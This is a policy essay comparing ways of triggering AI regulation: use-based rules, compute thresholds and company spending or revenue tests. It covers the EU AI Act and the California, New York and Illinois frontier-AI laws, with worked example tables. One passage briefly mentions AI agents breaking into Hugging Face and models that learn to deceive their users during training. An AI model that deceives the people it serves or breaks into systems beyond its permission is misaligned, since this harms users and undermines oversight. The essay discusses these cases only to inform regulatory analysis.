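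The EU's AI Act regulates many uses of AI as well as large models. It bans a few uses, such as exploiting the vulnerabilities of elderly or disabled people. It permits "high-risk" uses, such as running critical infrastructure and deciding who gets access to education, but attaches duties to them. There is little experience with these duties so far. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

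Texas considered a broader use-based law, HB 1709, until March 2025. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who oppose this approach, describe the bill as covering any AI system whose decisions could materially affect whether, or on what terms, a consumer gets things like jobs, banking, insurance or healthcare. Developers, distributors and business users would have had to write a risk management plan and an impact assessment for each such use. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that an employer might have needed both documents to advertise a vacancy on social media, where an algorithm determines who sees the post.

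Ball and Ramakrishnan give a small business as their example of such an employer, but they also say the bill exempted small businesses as users. The objection still applies to larger employers. If 200,000 companies each had one covered use and spent $10,000 on the paperwork, they would spend $2 billion in total. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier developers in the United States. If there were eight, each would have to spend $250 million to match that total.

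The duty can be worthwhile despite its high cost, because an employer that uses AI to reject applicants can compare rejection rates between groups, which the model's developer usually cannot do. A narrower bill that covered only final decisions about jobs, loans or insurance would keep that benefit with much less paperwork.

A more basic difficulty is that some of the worst harms involve no deployer who would comply with the law. The group in Yemen that used Claude for missile guidance would have ignored a requirement to file an impact assessment. Hacking is already a crime, so a rule against using AI for it would add little unless the police could catch more hackers. Sometimes no customer is involved, as when OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face. Ball and Ramakrishnan make a similar point about models that learn to deceive during training, since users cannot detect the deception and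 may be its victims.

Wang and colleagues partly allow for such cases. They would accept rules based on technical properties as a last resort, under three conditions:

- rules about uses and consequences are impractical for the risk in question,
- the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and
- the benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

They suggest that help with biological weapons might justify such a rule, because an attack could be irreversible. But these conditions do not justify a particular number of operations. A legislator would still have to show that the number separates models that could help an attacker from those that could not, which the case of o1-mini gives reason to doubt. Wang and colleagues also want regulators to protect barriers outside AI, such as controls on biological materials, which can stop an attacker regardless of the model used.

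### Developers: regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make a law's coverage depend mainly on the company. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one, on developing AI meant to match or surpass typical human ability across many intellectual tasks. The $1 billion figure is an illustration. They also leave open what duties the law would impose, which could range from simple disclosure to supervision as intensive as that of nuclear power plants.

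Supporters of regulating developers mainly argue that companies change more slowly than AI models do. US law regulates medicines product by product, because what a drug's maker does after the drug leaves the factory seldom makes it more dangerous. It regulates banks largely as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A company that hosts an AI model is more like a bank than a drug maker, because it can change the model's safeguards at any time, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

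Rules for the company can also cover activities that rules about a single model would miss. Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples include a company that:

- fails to protect a powerful training method from foreign spies,
- does not vet employees who could sabotage its safety systems,
- quietly abolishes an internal check on risky decisions,
- runs hundreds of small models together, each of them below the compute line,
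- combines a capable agent that knows little biology with a weaker model that knows a lot, or
- uses a model internally, for example to trade on financial markets.

Under a law that attaches to developers, nobody also has to decide whether a change counts as a new model, an update or a better scaffold. A covered company could report at regular intervals on any major capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and report separately before a decision likely to add substantial risk. An essay in Fortune (2026) likewise argues against certifying a model once, and proposes continuous evaluation through a safety management system.

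As Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge, however, most of these advantages come from the duty, and a model-based trigger could lead to the same duty. A statute could impose company-wide duties on any developer that had trained at least one model above 10²⁶ operations, which they call a sensible intermediate step. The advantage of the spending trigger itself is that it does not depend on how a company makes its models capable, so it would still cover a company that moved its budget from training to reasoning at the time of use.

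Companies might try to avoid the trigger by dividing their research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat firms under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few companies. This reply works well for corporate structure but less well for deciding which spending counts. A company that builds a data centre partly for research and partly for customers has to divide the cost between the two. Under a compute threshold, it would similarly have to decide which operations count as training, though accountants have more practice at dividing costs.

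Small, capable companies are harder to deal with. If dangerous abilities became cheap to develop, many developers below the $1 billion line could offer them. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the largest developers would still need special rules, because the most capable systems would create risks of their own. For developers below the line, they admit to having no "very good answer". A second set of company rules might work if there were only a few such developers. If there were many, governments might consider restricting who could own powerful models, but this would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about investing heavily in the defence of critical infrastructure.

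They do not address how the trigger would apply to foreign developers. An American regulator can demand OpenAI's accounts but would struggle to check what Moonshot spent in China. It also has little leverage over a company that only publishes weights and has no staff or customers in the United States. A developer with lower salaries, or one that trained on the outputs of a rival's model, could also build an equally capable model for less, so its spending might not set off the trigger.

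Compute triggers have a similar gap. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese training runs have stayed well below 10²⁶ operations, so the DeepSeek model that Vapor Panda used was probably below California's threshold, though it may have been above the EU's.

### What three states have enacted

The AI laws in California, New York and Illinois all combine a test of the model with a test of company size. Governor Pritzker signed the most recent, Illinois's SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

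| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model test | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | Developer of a frontier model |
| Company test for the heavier duties | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue | Revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and release reports; report serious incidents | Largely the same, with rules and enforcement by the Department of Financial Services | Largely the same, plus a yearly independent audit |
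| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes, with an anonymous channel inside the company |

California's SB 53 requires any developer that has trained a model above the compute threshold to publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions. Heavier duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Counting affiliates, as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend, makes it harder for a company to escape these duties by creating subsidiaries. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. A developer is therefore covered because of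 a model it has trained, but several of its duties concern the company as a whole.

SB 53's duty to follow a published framework turns previously voluntary policies into legal obligations. But the developer still writes the framework and sets the thresholds. If it weakens them, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but the law does not require approval for the change.

SB 53 treats marginal risk more strictly. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people could already get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore cannot excuse its model's dangerous answers by showing that a rival's model gives them too. This prevents the baseline from rising with every release, at least for risks from information.

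New York changed its test for which companies the RAISE Act covers before the act took effect. As first signed in December 2025, the act defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute. An amendment replaced this with a test based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the governor had complained that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and that the changes brought it closer to California's law. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, according to IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher.

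Revenue is easy to check, and using it keeps the heaviest duties on companies that can afford them. But it is a worse guide to danger than spending, because a laboratory with $2 billion from investors and nothing yet on sale could train a very capable model and avoid the heavier duties. The original New York test and Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would both have covered that laboratory.

California's legislators also narrowed their bill to reduce opposition. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Illinois then adopted a law that requires large developers to be audited every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*,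 2026). The law also sets requirements for the auditor's competence and independence and for publishing the report.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the exercise as a compliance audit. Like Anthropic's yearly check on its own procedures, the audit may therefore leave open whether the company's framework is good enough. It is still useful because outsiders currently have little way of knowing whether a company ran the tests it promised.

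California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions that determine who is covered. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered and whether outsiders can verify it, but it can only advise. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust who was covered. Legislators removed that power, so changing the definitions requires a new law.

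### One company and one model under each trigger

Suppose a company spends $1.4 billion a year on AI research, has $300 million in revenue, and trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The model is very good at finding software flaws. The table follows the company through a series of changes, each added to the ones before. The use-based rule is a simplified version of HB 1709 that covers only hiring decisions.

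| Change | EU line of 10²⁵ | California SB 53 | Hiring rule | $1 billion spending test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company sells the model to programmers for debugging | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies |
| A hospital also uses it to rank job applicants | Applies | Does not apply | Applies | Applies |
| Further training raises the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations | Applies | Lighter duties | Applies | Applies |
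| The company's revenue rises to $600 million | Applies | Heavier duties from the next year | Applies | Applies |
| The company cuts research spending to $900 million | Applies | Heavier duties | Applies | Lapses after a year |

The model could find software flaws from the start, but the company has no duties under SB 53 until the third row. The spending test no longer applies in the last row, although the model is as capable as before. The hiring rule depends on none of these numbers and covers a harm that the other three mostly do not. But that rule gives nobody a reason to check whether one of the programmers in the first row is a criminal looking for flaws to exploit.

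Suppose a rival spends $200 million, trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations that is just as good at finding flaws, and publishes the weights. The rival falls below the EU's and California's compute thresholds and the $1 billion test, and the hiring rule would apply only if an employer used the model to choose staff. California's legislators foresaw this kind of case and wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

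Legislators could lower the compute line to 5 × 10²⁴, but this would cover many harmless models, and the next efficient developer might still stay below it. In the EU, the Commission can also designate a model whatever its training compute, but it would first have to learn that the model was dangerous. Caputo expects the 10²⁵ line to matter more in practice than a mere presumption should, because an office with few staff needs some way to decide which models to examine. If the office examined the rival's model only after its release, it could still impose duties on the developer, but by then anyone might have a copy.
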